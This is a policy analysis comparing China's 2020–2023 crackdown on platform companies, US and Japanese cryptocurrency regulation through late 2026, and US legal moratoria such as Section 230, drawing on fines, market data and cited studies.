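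Regulators then ordered Ant to become a financial holding company, with strict capital requirements, and to separate payments from lending. A Peterson Institute fellow wrote in the DigiChina forum that Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies and would keep only 35 per cent of its credit-scoring business. Ma lost control of the company.

### The fines and the fall in share prices

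The campaign soon spread beyond finance. In December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the antitrust authority, opened a case against Alibaba over "choose one from two". SAMR finished the case in four months, although such cases can take years. In July 2021 it blocked a merger of the two largest video game streaming sites and ordered Tencent's music company to end its exclusive deals with record labels.

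The largest fines are below. The figures for Alibaba, Ant and Tencent's payment company Tenpay appear in KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*, Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023) and Daily Sabah.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April 2021 | RMB 18.2 billion (US$2.8 billion) | Forcing merchants to sell only on its platform |
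| Meituan (food delivery) | October 2021 | About US$0.5 billion | Similar exclusive dealing |
| Didi | July 2022 | RMB 8.026 billion (US$1.2 billion) | Illegal handling of personal data |
| Ant | July 2023 | RMB 7.123 billion (US$984 million) | Breaches of financial rules |
| Tenpay | July 2023 | RMB 2.4 billion (about US$0.3 billion) | Breaches of rules on customer data and other matters |

These fines add up to almost $6 billion, and investors lost far more. The Hong Kong shares of Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com lost about $1.1 trillion in value between November 2020 and July 2023, according to Refinitiv data cited by Asia Financial. This estimate is the total fall in market value, so it includes the effects of everything else that influenced the shares, such as China's Covid lockdowns and weak recovery. The size of the loss also depends on the starting date. Fortune (2021)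 counted a loss of $823 billion in less than five months by starting from the peak in February 2021.

An event study better isolates the effect of a single announcement. It compares a share's return over a few days with the return predicted from the whole market's movement. If Alibaba's shares normally move in line with the market but fall 12 per cent while the market falls 2 per cent, the abnormal return is minus 10 per cent. A study of the antitrust case against Alibaba, published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), estimated abnormal returns between minus 8.6 and minus 18.2 per cent. *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value*, by Huang, Yin and colleagues, also found that opening an antitrust investigation in China significantly reduced the company's market value. These results show that the crackdown hurt share prices, but not that it caused the whole $1.1 trillion fall.

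### Why the policy swung

Zhang attributes the swing to how information moves through the Chinese state. The top leaders have great power but little specialist knowledge, so they depend on agencies whose officials' promotions they control. While the leaders are promoting innovation, keeping quiet is safer for an official's career than challenging a successful company, so the leaders learn of problems late. Companies use the delay to lobby, and censorship limits complaints from customers and workers.

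Eventually a crisis forces the leaders to pay attention and demand action. The same incentives that made officials lenient then make them severe, because severity proves an agency's loyalty and brings it money and staff. Courts seldom restrain the agencies. Zhang calls this the HAPPY model: a hierarchical process, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant firms and a public that must "yelp" to be heard. The Wire China's *China's Tech Rectification* (2023) supports part of this model, reporting that SAMR, a new agency, used competition cases to raise its profile and win funding.

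*The Great Rectification* (Creemers, 2023) instead describes a correction with six policy goals, including managing economic risk and controlling online content. In the DigiChina forum, Rogier Creemers pointed out that officials had been drafting two major data laws since 2018, and that the State Council's 2019 plan for platforms outlined many of the later measures. He thinks the popular explanation that President Xi Jinping wanted to punish Jack Ma is incomplete, because Tencent and Didi suffered too.

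The dates support Creemers on the content of the new rules. The central bank was drafting its rules two years before Ma's speech, so the speech cannot have caused them, though it probably affected their timing and severity. But leaders probably did not plan the whole campaign in advance. In May 2020 they again promised "accommodative and prudential regulation", and they let one regulator rush Ant's listing, then cancelled it two days before trading was due to begin. The response to Didi also looks improvised, because the CAC proposed mandatory security reviews before foreign listings only after Didi had listed.

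Zhang's theory explains this abruptness better, but it overstates how little the leaders knew. They had set up the committee on financial stability in 2017 to catch financial products that no regulator clearly covered. JD.com had accused Alibaba of exclusive dealing in 2015, so the antitrust authority also had the information it needed. Incentives seem to have mattered more than ignorance, because the authority's officials had little reason to act until the leaders wanted action.

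Data security explains the treatment of Didi, but not why the campaign began eight months earlier with a lender and a shopping site. The Communist Party's desire for control fits the "golden shares" that state bodies have taken in some platform companies, which can come with board seats. It explains technical measures, such as capital requirements for lenders, less well. Most likely, regulators had prepared many of the rules in advance, and the incentives Zhang describes led them to impose the rules together and with unusual force.

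### Were there warning signs?

Creemers wrote that anyone who claimed not to have seen the campaign coming "wasn't looking", and there were signs. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2018 that China would tighten its rules on five financial giants. The collapse of peer-to-peer lending had made regulators nervous about other online finance. In September 2020, after Ant had applied to sell shares, the central bank indicated that it would regulate Ant as a financial holding company.

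But the government was also sending the opposite signal. Its 2019 guideline for platforms promised "inclusiveness and prudence". Ant's investors had strong reason to study the risks, yet they ordered many more shares than were on sale. A careful observer could have predicted stricter rules for online lenders, but not that the authorities would stop Ant's share sale at the last moment or keep Didi out of app stores for 18 months.

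The crackdown came with very little notice, but the largest companies survived. Private tutoring companies fared much worse because the government made them abandon their main business and become non-profit organisations.

### What the crackdown achieved and what it cost

Regulators made online lenders hold more capital against their loans. This was regulatory learning, since it addressed a risk that the central bank had seen growing at Ant. Officials also began to review mergers that they had ignored for years, although the maximum fine for a past failure to notify was only RMB 500,000 and they did not undo any old deals. The antitrust bureau planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. Lobbying still had some effect, as the final antitrust guidelines of February 2021 omitted draft provisions that would have made it easier to prove that a platform was dominant.

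Zhang wrote in 2022 that the campaign seemed to have restored some balance between innovation and regulation. In a later interview, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* in The Strategist, she saw "few, if any, positive outcomes" and thought the campaign had strengthened the largest companies' position and driven investors away.

Research on start-ups supports this more pessimistic view. Rong, Sokol and colleagues summarise their paper *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. They compared 41 industries in which the big platforms had been active with 127 others, before and after the February 2021 guidelines, and attributed the difference in how the two groups changed to the policy. After the guidelines, the affected industries had about 23 per cent fewer investments a month and 17 per cent fewer new firms, relative to the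 others. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding.

The guidelines came during a wider campaign, so these figures probably reflect more than antitrust. They may also overstate the loss, because an investor who moved money from a shopping app to a robotics company would lower the figure for the first group and raise it for the second. Creemers notes that venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, which fits such a shift.

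There is less evidence on jobs. In the DigiChina forum, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group used data from Maimai, a Chinese careers site, to show that new hiring at the top platform companies was 50 per cent lower in December 2021 than a year earlier. Technology hiring was booming elsewhere, so the crackdown is a plausible cause, but the data cannot separate its effect from that of China's other economic problems.

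### Reassuring private companies

Officials began to soften their tone towards platform companies in 2022. In May, Vice-Premier Liu He spoke in favour of supporting them, and in December leaders at the Party's annual economic conference promised to help them grow and hire. In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the banking regulator whose warning had preceded the run on peer-to-peer platforms, said that the clean-up of platforms' financial businesses was "basically complete".

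When regulators fined Ant and Tenpay in July 2023, they said they were moving to "normalised supervision". Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, interpreted the fines as the end of the crackdown, and Alibaba's American shares rose 6 per cent. Days later the state planning agency praised Alibaba and Tencent for their contributions to innovation. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada linked the friendlier approach to weak consumer spending, youth unemployment and tensions with the United States. In November 2024 the State Council promised platforms more support (CGTN, 2024).

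The new financial, data and antitrust rules stayed in force, and regulators have since begun another campaign, this time against destructive competition between platforms. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) reports that they started with hotels and restaurants and issued a list of 49 prohibited practices.

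## Cryptocurrency in the United States and Japan

American policy on cryptocurrency has swung as widely as China's policy on platform companies. China's leaders changed course within months, under the same party and president, while the American swings mostly followed elections and changes of leadership at the regulators. For several years after Bitcoin appeared in 2009, federal agencies issued guidance and left the industry largely alone. From 2017 the SEC sued companies under securities laws from the 1930s but wrote no new rules for them. In 2025, under new leaders, the SEC dropped its largest cases, and it has since begun writing the exemptions the industry wanted. Japan has licensed crypto exchanges since 2017, while the United States still has no federal licence designed for them.

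### What a token is and why its legal label matters

A cryptocurrency is a digital asset that people can send to one another without a bank, because a network of computers keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns what. A token is a unit recorded on a blockchain. No company issues Bitcoin, but a start-up can create tokens and sell them to raise money.

An exchange is a company through which customers trade tokens for dollars or other tokens. It usually also holds its customers' tokens and cash, and it may trade on its own account. In American share trading, separate firms do most of these jobs. A crypto customer whose account shows one bitcoin often has only the exchange's promise to hand it over.

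The SEC regulates securities, such as shares and bonds. Anyone selling a security to the public must register the sale and publish information about the business, unless an exemption applies. Exchanges and brokers that handle securities must register too. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures contracts on commodities such as wheat and gold. It can also pursue fraud and manipulation in ordinary trading of the commodities themselves, but it has little power to set rules for that trading. A token therefore comes under a full set of federal rules if it counts as a security, but very few if it counts as a commodity.

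US courts use a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case to decide whether something is a security. A Florida company called Howey sold investors plots of orange grove, along with contracts to tend the trees and share the profits. The Court held that this was an "investment contract", a kind of security, because people had put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from the efforts of others.

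If a start-up sells a million tokens at $1 each to pay for software, and tells buyers that the tokens will be worth more when the software is finished, the sale looks much like the orange grove case. Bitcoin does not, because no promoter is doing the work. Resale is harder to classify. If one stranger sells the start-up's token to another on an exchange three years later, the start-up receives nothing and has no contract with the buyer. The industry argued that such a trade involves no security. The SEC's lawyers replied that the buyer is still betting on the start-up's work.

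### Tolerance and scattered guidance, 2013–2017

Several agencies regulated the part of the business that concerned them. In March 2013 the Treasury's financial crime unit told exchanges that they were money transmitters, so they had to register, check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. In 2014 the tax authority classified cryptocurrency as property, and in 2015 the CFTC declared bitcoin a commodity. Most states applied their licensing laws for money transfer businesses. New York created a special licence in 2015, and several exchanges left the state instead of applying for it.

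Each federal agency answered a narrow question, and none was responsible for protecting customers by checking that an exchange still had their money. Nobody in Washington decided to wait, so McConnell and 't Hart's categories fit this period poorly.

The SEC entered the dispute through the DAO, an investment fund run by software. In 2016 the DAO raised about $150 million by selling tokens that let buyers vote on projects and share in the returns. A hacker soon diverted about a third of the money. In July 2017 the SEC published a report concluding that the tokens were securities, but it brought no charges. Blockworks, a crypto news and data company, treats this report as the start of the practice that led to lawsuits against issuers and exchanges.

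### Enforcement without new rules, 2017–2022

Start-ups raised billions of dollars from token sales in 2017 and 2018, and almost none registered with the SEC. The SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, told senators in February 2018 that every such sale he had seen involved a security. Four months later a senior SEC official said in a speech that ether, the second largest cryptocurrency, was not a security, although its developers had first sold it to the public. He reasoned that its network had become so decentralised that buyers no longer depended on one group's efforts. The speech was not binding, and the SEC never turned it into a rule. In 2019 SEC staff published a list of several dozen factors that could make a token a security, without saying how much each counted.

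The SEC won most of its early cases. The messaging company Telegram had raised $1.7 billion for a planned token when a judge blocked the token's launch in March 2020, and it agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors. The case against Ripple was more difficult. Ripple had been selling its token, XRP, for about seven years when the SEC sued in December 2020. In July 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that Ripple had broken the law when it sold to institutions, but not when it sold to the public on exchanges, because those buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same court declined to draw that distinction in a different case.

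Gary Gensler, who became the SEC's chairman in 2021, said that most tokens were securities, that the law was already clear and that exchanges should come in and register. In July 2022 the largest American exchange, Coinbase, formally asked the SEC to write rules for the industry. The SEC refused in December 2023. In January 2025 an appeals court held that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal, but did not order it to write rules.

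During these years the SEC chose not to write new rules but enforced existing ones against a few companies. Firms it had not yet sued could keep growing, and their customers had little reason to think anything was wrong.

### Terra and FTX

TerraUSD was a stablecoin without dollar reserves. It relied on a promise that anyone could swap one TerraUSD for one dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a second token. When Luna traded at $80, each swap created an eightieth of a Luna. At 80 cents, each swap created 1.25 Luna, a hundred times as many. When many holders swapped at once in May 2022, the system created so much Luna that its price fell, and each further swap then created even more. About $40 billion of market value disappeared within days.

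Many holders were attracted by a linked savings scheme that paid almost 20 per cent a year. As with China's lending platforms, the high rate brought in money that they could withdraw at any time. The crypto lender Celsius had promised customers high interest on their deposits, which it lent out. It stopped withdrawals in June and went bankrupt in July.

FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges and based in the Bahamas, failed for a different reason. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and let it use FTX customers' deposits. In November 2022 a press report about Alameda's finances frightened customers into trying to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all because about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

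FTX's bankruptcy plan promised most creditors about 118 per cent of their claims, based on their value in November 2022. When the court approved the plan in October 2024, a customer who had held one bitcoin was due about $20,000, but a bitcoin cost more than $60,000.

Taking customers' money, as FTX did, was a crime even without crypto rules, but nobody was checking that the deposits were there. FTX owned LedgerX, an American derivatives business that held a CFTC licence and had to keep customers' money separate. LedgerX stayed solvent while most of the group went bankrupt. American rules would have had less effect on FTX's main exchange, which was offshore and officially closed to Americans.

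### The 2023 lawsuits and their withdrawal

The SEC responded to the failures mainly with more lawsuits. In June 2023 it sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, and Coinbase for running unregistered securities businesses. It also accused Binance of mixing customers' funds with its own. It sued a third exchange, Kraken, in November. In March 2024 a judge allowed most of the Coinbase case to go ahead.

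After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the SEC's new leaders dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, the Kraken case in March and the Binance case in May, before any court reached a final judgment. In announcing the Coinbase dismissal, the SEC said that it was reforming its approach to the industry and that its decision did not depend on the merits of the case.

A regulator that uses lawsuits to define the law has to wait years for the courts to rule, and its next leaders can drop the suits before then. American crypto regulation can change with the party that controls the White House, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

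### Was there a lawful route?

The industry's main complaint is that the government's delay did the harm, because companies wanted rules and could not get them. Randall (2026), in *Atkins*, quotes SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda as saying that firms that tried to register met "a bureaucratic runaround with no resolution in sight". The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, blames "an activist SEC weaponized against this asset class" for sending companies abroad. A Coinbase executive told NPR that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight, and called this an abomination.

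Registering was difficult because a registered stock exchange can list only registered securities, and its members must be registered brokers. Almost no tokens were registered, so an exchange that complied would have had almost nothing to list. The broker Prometheum obtained an SEC licence for crypto securities in 2023 but had no tokens to offer customers in its early months. The rules for brokers and transfer agents were also written for markets where firms keep the record of ownership, whereas a blockchain keeps that record itself.

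Critics answer that the law was clear enough and companies disliked its requirements. The Howey test is deliberately broad so that promoters cannot escape it by renaming an investment. The SEC warned the industry in 2017, and judges mostly agreed with it about tokens that companies sold directly. Registration would have forced issuers to publish their finances and their insiders' holdings, which many had reasons to avoid. SIFMA's *Tokenized Securities Markets Require Strong Investor Protections, Not Broad Exemptive Relief* (2025) similarly argues that the same function needs the same regulation, whatever the technology. SIFMA represents banks and brokers, which would face new competition from exempt crypto firms.

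The critics are right about most token sales, since a start-up selling tokens to fund its own software had plenty of warning. The industry has a stronger case about exchanges. Two judges in the same court disagreed about sales on exchanges, and the SEC could have spent the years after 2017 writing a form of registration that a crypto exchange could use. The SEC later supported the industry's case when it exempted some trading in 2026 and accepted that requirements built around traditional order books did not suit the new systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026).

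Still, the largest losses came from Terra's unsound design and from FTX's founder stealing from customers, not from the lack of a suitable licence. A licence would have helped only if it had come with rules about reserves and customers' money, and regulators had enforced them.

### What small investors lost

Nobody knows exactly how much ordinary investors have lost, because exchanges do not publish their customers' results. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimates the losses from monthly downloads of crypto trading apps in many countries between August 2015 and December 2022. It assumes that each new user bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and another $100 every month afterwards. On that assumption, most users in nearly every country had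 lost money by the end of 2022, and the median user had put in $900 and lost $431. The paper also found that large holders sold while small investors bought after the failures of Terra and FTX.

The method measures when people arrived, which was mostly when prices were high, but not what they bought or when they sold. The result also depends on the date chosen. Bitcoin was below $17,000 at the end of 2022 and passed $120,000 in October 2025, so a user who kept everything until then made a large profit. A price display on CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) showed bitcoin at $52,800 in early December 2026, so many people who bought in 2025 were losing money. Buyers of smaller tokens often did worse, and holders of Luna lost almost everything.

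SIFMA reports that about 1.6 million traders lost roughly $19 billion in a crash on 10 October 2025, but does not explain how it calculated the losses. The same figures circulated at the time as the value of leveraged positions that exchanges had forcibly closed. A trader who puts up $1,000 to control a $10,000 position loses at most about $1,000 when the exchange closes it, so the actual losses were probably much smaller.

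Fraud is a separate cost. The FBI received about 150,000 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2024, with reported losses of $9.3 billion. Victims report these sums themselves, and many other victims never file a complaint. The total also includes scams that used crypto only for payment, and exchange licensing would not have stopped all of those.

### The stablecoin law and the Clarity Act

Congress passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It allows only approved companies, including bank subsidiaries, to issue stablecoins for payments in the United States. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of coins, and publish a monthly breakdown of those reserves. TerraUSD had no such reserves and could not have qualified. If an issuer fails, coin holders have first claim on the reserves.

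U.S. officials had seen the danger of stablecoins before TerraUSD failed. A presidential working group recommended strict supervision of stablecoin issuers in November 2021, six months before the collapse. The collapse probably did more to persuade Congress than to inform the experts.

The industry's larger goal was the Clarity Act, which would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the CFTC. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025. NPR reports that the Senate's version gave most of the responsibility to the CFTC, a far smaller agency. Critics called this a way to avoid strict supervision, but industry executives denied it.

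On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted on whether to take up the CLARITY Act. The motion needed 60 votes but received 49, with 50 against (CryptoDesk, *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate*, 2026). Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill remains on the Senate's calendar, although Senator Cynthia Lummis, its main sponsor there, said, "It's over."

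The SEC had already started to act without Congress. In March 2026 it published an interpretation of when a token is a security, and on 18 August it proposed a set of rules called Regulation Crypto Assets. As Randall describes the proposal, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without registering. Other issuers could raise up to $20 million a year, or up to $75 million a year if they published audited accounts and regular reports. A safe harbour would take tokens that met certain conditions out of the securities laws altogether. The proposal would also override state registration rules for sales that complied, but states could still prosecute fraud.

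These rules would be more durable than a lawsuit, because a later SEC could repeal them only through another public procedure. But they are still a proposal, and they deal mainly with raising money. They do not create the federal licence for exchanges that seemed urgent after FTX failed.

### A five-year exemption for tokenised shares

Two days after the Senate vote, the SEC exempted some trading in tokenised shares from registration until 17 September 2031. A tokenised share is a blockchain token that carries the rights of an ordinary listed share, including votes and dividends. As of March, the SEC treated these tokens like any other securities and had created no exemption for them (Dunshee and Hooper, 2026).

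The new venues, called Tokenized Securities Venues, use automated market makers, which are programs that trade from a pool of assets at a price set by a formula. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokenised shares and $100,000 in stablecoins, and the formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. The starting price is $100 a share. A customer who buys 10 shares must leave the pool with 990 shares and about $101,010, so they pay about $1,010, or $101 a share. Nobody posts offers to buy or sell, so the usual rules about offers make little sense.

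According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption limits the number of shares a venue can offer and the volume of trading in each, bans lending to customers, and requires venues to stop trading when trading in the ordinary share stops. Venues must publish their trades promptly and open their records to the SEC. The laws against fraud and manipulation still apply.

SEC leaders described the order as a way to learn. According to WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026), Atkins called it an interim step after Congress failed to pass the Clarity Act, and Commissioner Hester Peirce said it would let the SEC see how tokenised and ordinary markets interact. Uyeda cited money market funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds as older products that the agency had first allowed through exemptions. The SEC's long experience with exchange-traded funds led to a sensible general rule, but the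 money market fund industry grew so large under its exemption that it defeated strict regulation after 2008.

The exemption resembles the British sandbox in having caps and an end date, but it has fewer protections in two respects. First, the order lets the public in, whereas SIFMA had recommended opening such schemes only to sophisticated investors at first. OKXICE (2026), a venue owned equally by the crypto exchange OKX and Intercontinental Exchange, the parent of the New York Stock Exchange, says in its public notice that it will serve retail investors. Second, according to the same notice, OKXICE is not registered with the SEC, and the agency will not review unfair refusals of access.

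The other weakness is that someone unconnected with a company can tokenise its shares for trading on the venues. Ledger Insights' *SEC tokenized stock exemption to cover DeFi trading of third party tokens* reported in May 2026 that a draft might allow this without the company's consent. The SEC delayed the plan that month while it considered the views of stock exchanges and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Delays Plan Allowing for Crypto Versions of US Stocks* (2026). The final order gives the company 30 days to object after a venue notifies it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Time-Sensitive Update on New SEC Tokenization Rule* (2026) warned its members that no process exists for removing the tokens later, so overlooking the notice could have permanent effects. Collingridge would have advised a rule that lets companies correct such mistakes.

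Most companies that OKXICE approached objected. Its notice of 2 November listed 56 objections, including those of Amazon, Netflix and Tesla, according to EconoTimes' *OKXICE Share-Token Objections Reach 56 in Nov. 2 Notice* (2026). The venue originally chose the shares of 62 companies, though it may have approached others since. *Issuers Have 'Little Reason' to Allow 3rd Party Stock Tokenization* (Basar, 2026) says companies object because they take the risk while the tokenisers get the revenue. CoinLab adds that some companies feared effects on their share price and on how easily investors could trade. Companies that agree may therefore be unusual, and the SEC will learn less from them about how tokenised trading would work for the shares that most people own.

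Trading has begun on a small scale. A venue called TSV LLC offers tokenised shares of Canton Strategic Holdings, whose tokens trade on the Canton Network.

The SEC issued the exemption order without the usual public consultation, so it took effect immediately, and the SEC asked for comments afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the order but called for formal rulemaking before any part of it becomes permanent. SIFMA's *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026) raised questions about issuers' consent and the limits on trading volume.

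The SEC's plans for permanent rules are still vague. In November the head of its trading division said he expected a proposal in 2027, according to Basis Desk's *SEC Targets 2027 for Tokenized Stock Rule Proposal* (2026). Two days later Kristin Johnson, a Democratic nominee to the commission, told senators that she preferred formal rulemaking to the temporary exemption, according to Basis Desk's *SEC Nominees Back Rulemaking for Tokenized Stocks* (2026). On 3 December Atkins told an advisory committee that he wanted staff to consider such rules quickly "in the coming months", but he gave no timetable or draft, according to CoinLab. The rules may be delayed, as the exemption was. Atkins had hoped to have it in place by the end of 2025, according to The Block's *SEC Chair Atkins pushes 'innovation exemption' to fast-track crypto products* (2025).

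### Has the industry become too strong to regulate?

The industry spent heavily to change its regulators. Fairshake, a political committee funded mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. About $40 million went to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the banking committee and had blocked industry bills. Most of Fairshake's advertisements did not mention crypto. Politicians could conclude that opposing the industry was politically risky even if voters did not care about crypto. Fairshake started 2026 with about $190 million, and AI companies have also begun to spend on elections.

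Davis-Diver (2026) points out in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the Clarity Act failed in the Senate despite the industry's unparalleled spending in that year's midterm elections. Perhaps the industry can punish individual opponents but cannot hold together 60 senators for a complicated bill. Passing a federal law requires many people to agree, which protects an industry from strict laws but also makes it hard for the industry to get its own bills passed.

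The number of voters who hold crypto is less clear. The industry says there are tens of millions of owners. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 household survey, 8 per cent of adults, or around 21 million people, said they had held or used cryptocurrency in the previous year. That is enough for politicians to notice, but most owners do not depend on crypto as Uber's drivers depend on the app, and the share of adults who held or used it fell after the 2022 failures, from 12 per cent in 2021.

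Links with banks could make the industry harder to regulate than its votes do. In 2022 these links were few, and Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that the crypto crash had little effect on the wider financial system. But Silvergate, a Californian bank that served crypto firms, lost about two thirds of those firms' deposits in the last three months of 2022 and closed in 2023. In March 2023 the issuer of the stablecoin USDC had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. The coin fell below 90 cents and recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Since then investment funds that hold bitcoin have opened to ordinary savers, bank subsidiaries have gained the right to issue stablecoins, and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange has gone into business with OKX. An official who wanted to close a large crypto firm would now have to consider how that might affect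 banks and pension savers.

Some evidence from the SEC's retreat on crypto meets the test for lock-in, but the retreat looks more like the capture of a regulator through an election than an industry that has grown too large to control. In 2022 and 2023 the SEC proposed rules that would have widened the legal definition of an exchange to cover more crypto trading and tightened the requirements for safekeeping clients' assets. It withdrew both proposals in June 2025 and also dropped the lawsuits. The officials who withdrew the rules did not want them, so this was not a failed attempt to regulate. President Trump had campaigned on supporting crypto, and his family has its own crypto business. A future government could start again, though it would face bigger firms, more bank connections and exemptions that companies had built their businesses on.

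### Japan's licences

Japan had its first disaster before the United States did. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, went bankrupt in February 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, although it later found 200,000 of them. The governing party decided that June not to regulate for the time being, so Japan also waited. The policy changed after international bodies called in 2015 for controls on money laundering through exchanges, and parliament passed a law in 2016 that took effect in April 2017.

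The law required exchanges to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA), hold at least ¥10 million of capital, keep customers' assets separate from their own and undergo audits. These requirements were modest, but someone now had a legal duty to check that exchanges met them. Existing exchanges could keep operating while the FSA considered their applications.

Coincheck was one of those firms. On 26 January 2018, thieves took about ¥58 billion (more than $500 million) of a token called NEM, which Coincheck had kept in a wallet connected to the internet. The FSA had not yet approved Coincheck, though people often describe the theft as having happened despite licensing. The transitional arrangement had let the firm advertise heavily and add customers without meeting the standard. That March, Coincheck paid about 260,000 customers in cash from its own funds. Later that year, thieves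 stole about ¥7 billion from Zaif, which was fully registered.

The FSA responded by inspecting the industry and ordering several firms to suspend business. A study group it set up reported in December 2018, and Parliament acted on the findings in 2019. Since May 2020 exchanges have had to keep at least 95 per cent of customers' tokens offline and match the rest one for one with tokens they own. Customers have first claim on these assets if the exchange fails. The storage rule passes the test for regulatory learning because it addresses the weakness the thieves had used.

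The collapse of FTX tested the rules. FTX had bought a registered Japanese exchange early in 2022 and renamed it FTX Japan. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX went bankrupt, the FSA ordered FTX Japan to stop trading and keep its assets in Japan. FTX Japan held its customers' cash and tokens separately, and its lawyers concluded that these did not belong to the bankrupt group under Japanese law. Its customers began withdrawing their assets on 21 February 2023, while customers of the main exchange received their first payments in 2025.

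| Exchange | Legal position at the time | What went missing | What customers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, 2014 | No licence existed | About 850,000 bitcoins, of which it later found 200,000 | First payments in bitcoin in 2024 |
| Coincheck, 2018 | Applied, not yet registered | About ¥58 billion of tokens | Cash from the company within two months |
| FTX main exchange, 2022 | Based in the Bahamas | About $8 billion | Payments from 2025, at 2022 prices |
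| FTX Japan, 2022 | Registered in Japan | Nothing | Their own assets, from February 2023 |
| DMM Bitcoin, 2024 | Registered in Japan | About ¥48 billion of bitcoin | Full cover from its parent group |

The two FTX rows are the most useful comparison because the same owner ran both businesses and the same panic hit them. But FTX had owned the Japanese company for only a few months and might eventually have moved its assets abroad, so the rules were not the only difference. The FSA's order probably mattered as much as the rule on separate assets, and the agency could issue that order within hours because it already supervised the firm.

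Thefts continued under licensing, including one at DMM Bitcoin in 2024. Customers there recovered their money because a wealthy group backed the exchange, which closed afterwards. Japan's caution also had drawbacks. Its exchanges offered far fewer tokens than foreign ones, partly because an industry body screened each new token. Some developers moved to places such as Singapore, although high taxes on crypto profits were another reason to leave.

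The European Union has since taken a similar approach. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires exchanges to get a licence in one member state before serving the whole union. Existing firms had until July 2026 at the latest to get one.

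## Legal moratoria on rules for the internet and for passenger spaceflight

The SEC could have written rules for crypto exchanges at any time after 2017 but chose not to. Congress has sometimes required such restraint by law. In 1996 it shielded websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. In 1998 it barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, and in 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft. Congress has extended each ban eight times. It then made the tax ban permanent, and it most recently extended the spaceflight ban to January 2028.

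Defenders of wait-and-see regulation cite the internet more often than any other industry. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) uses it as one of three precedents, along with commercial flight and biotechnology.

### The liability shield of 1996

In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for an anonymous user's message that accused an investment firm of fraud. Prodigy moderated its message boards, so the court treated it like a newspaper that chooses which letters to print. A service that removed nothing would have been safer from such lawsuits. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden thought this punished companies for cleaning up their sites, and in February 1996 Congress passed their remedy, now known as Section 230.

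Under Section 230, a website or internet provider does not count as the publisher of what someone else posts. It is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it finds objectionable. The section overrides conflicting state laws, but it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing, someone advertised T-shirts on AOL that joked about the attack and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even though Zeran had told the company about the posts.

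Section 230 is an unusual form of forbearance because it restrains courts more than regulators. It removed part of the general law that Dickinson relies on to cover new inventions. Zeran could still have sued the person who wrote the posts, but nobody knew who that was. Congress set no end date for the immunity and ordered no study of its effects. It first narrowed the immunity significantly in 2018, when it withdrew protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking.

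### The 1997 Framework

The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* applied a similar approach to all online business. President Clinton directed every department and agency to follow its principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). The White House argued that technology was moving so fast that rules would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". For electronic payments, it preferred to monitor experiments case by case but accepted that self-regulation might not be enough in the long run.

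The administration still wanted government to act in some areas. It supported stronger copyright treaties and a uniform law of online contracts. It also wanted countries to agree quickly to keep the internet free of tariffs, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". This is Collingridge's point about entrenchment, applied to tariffs instead of technology. In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization temporarily agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed that agreement repeatedly over the next 25 years.

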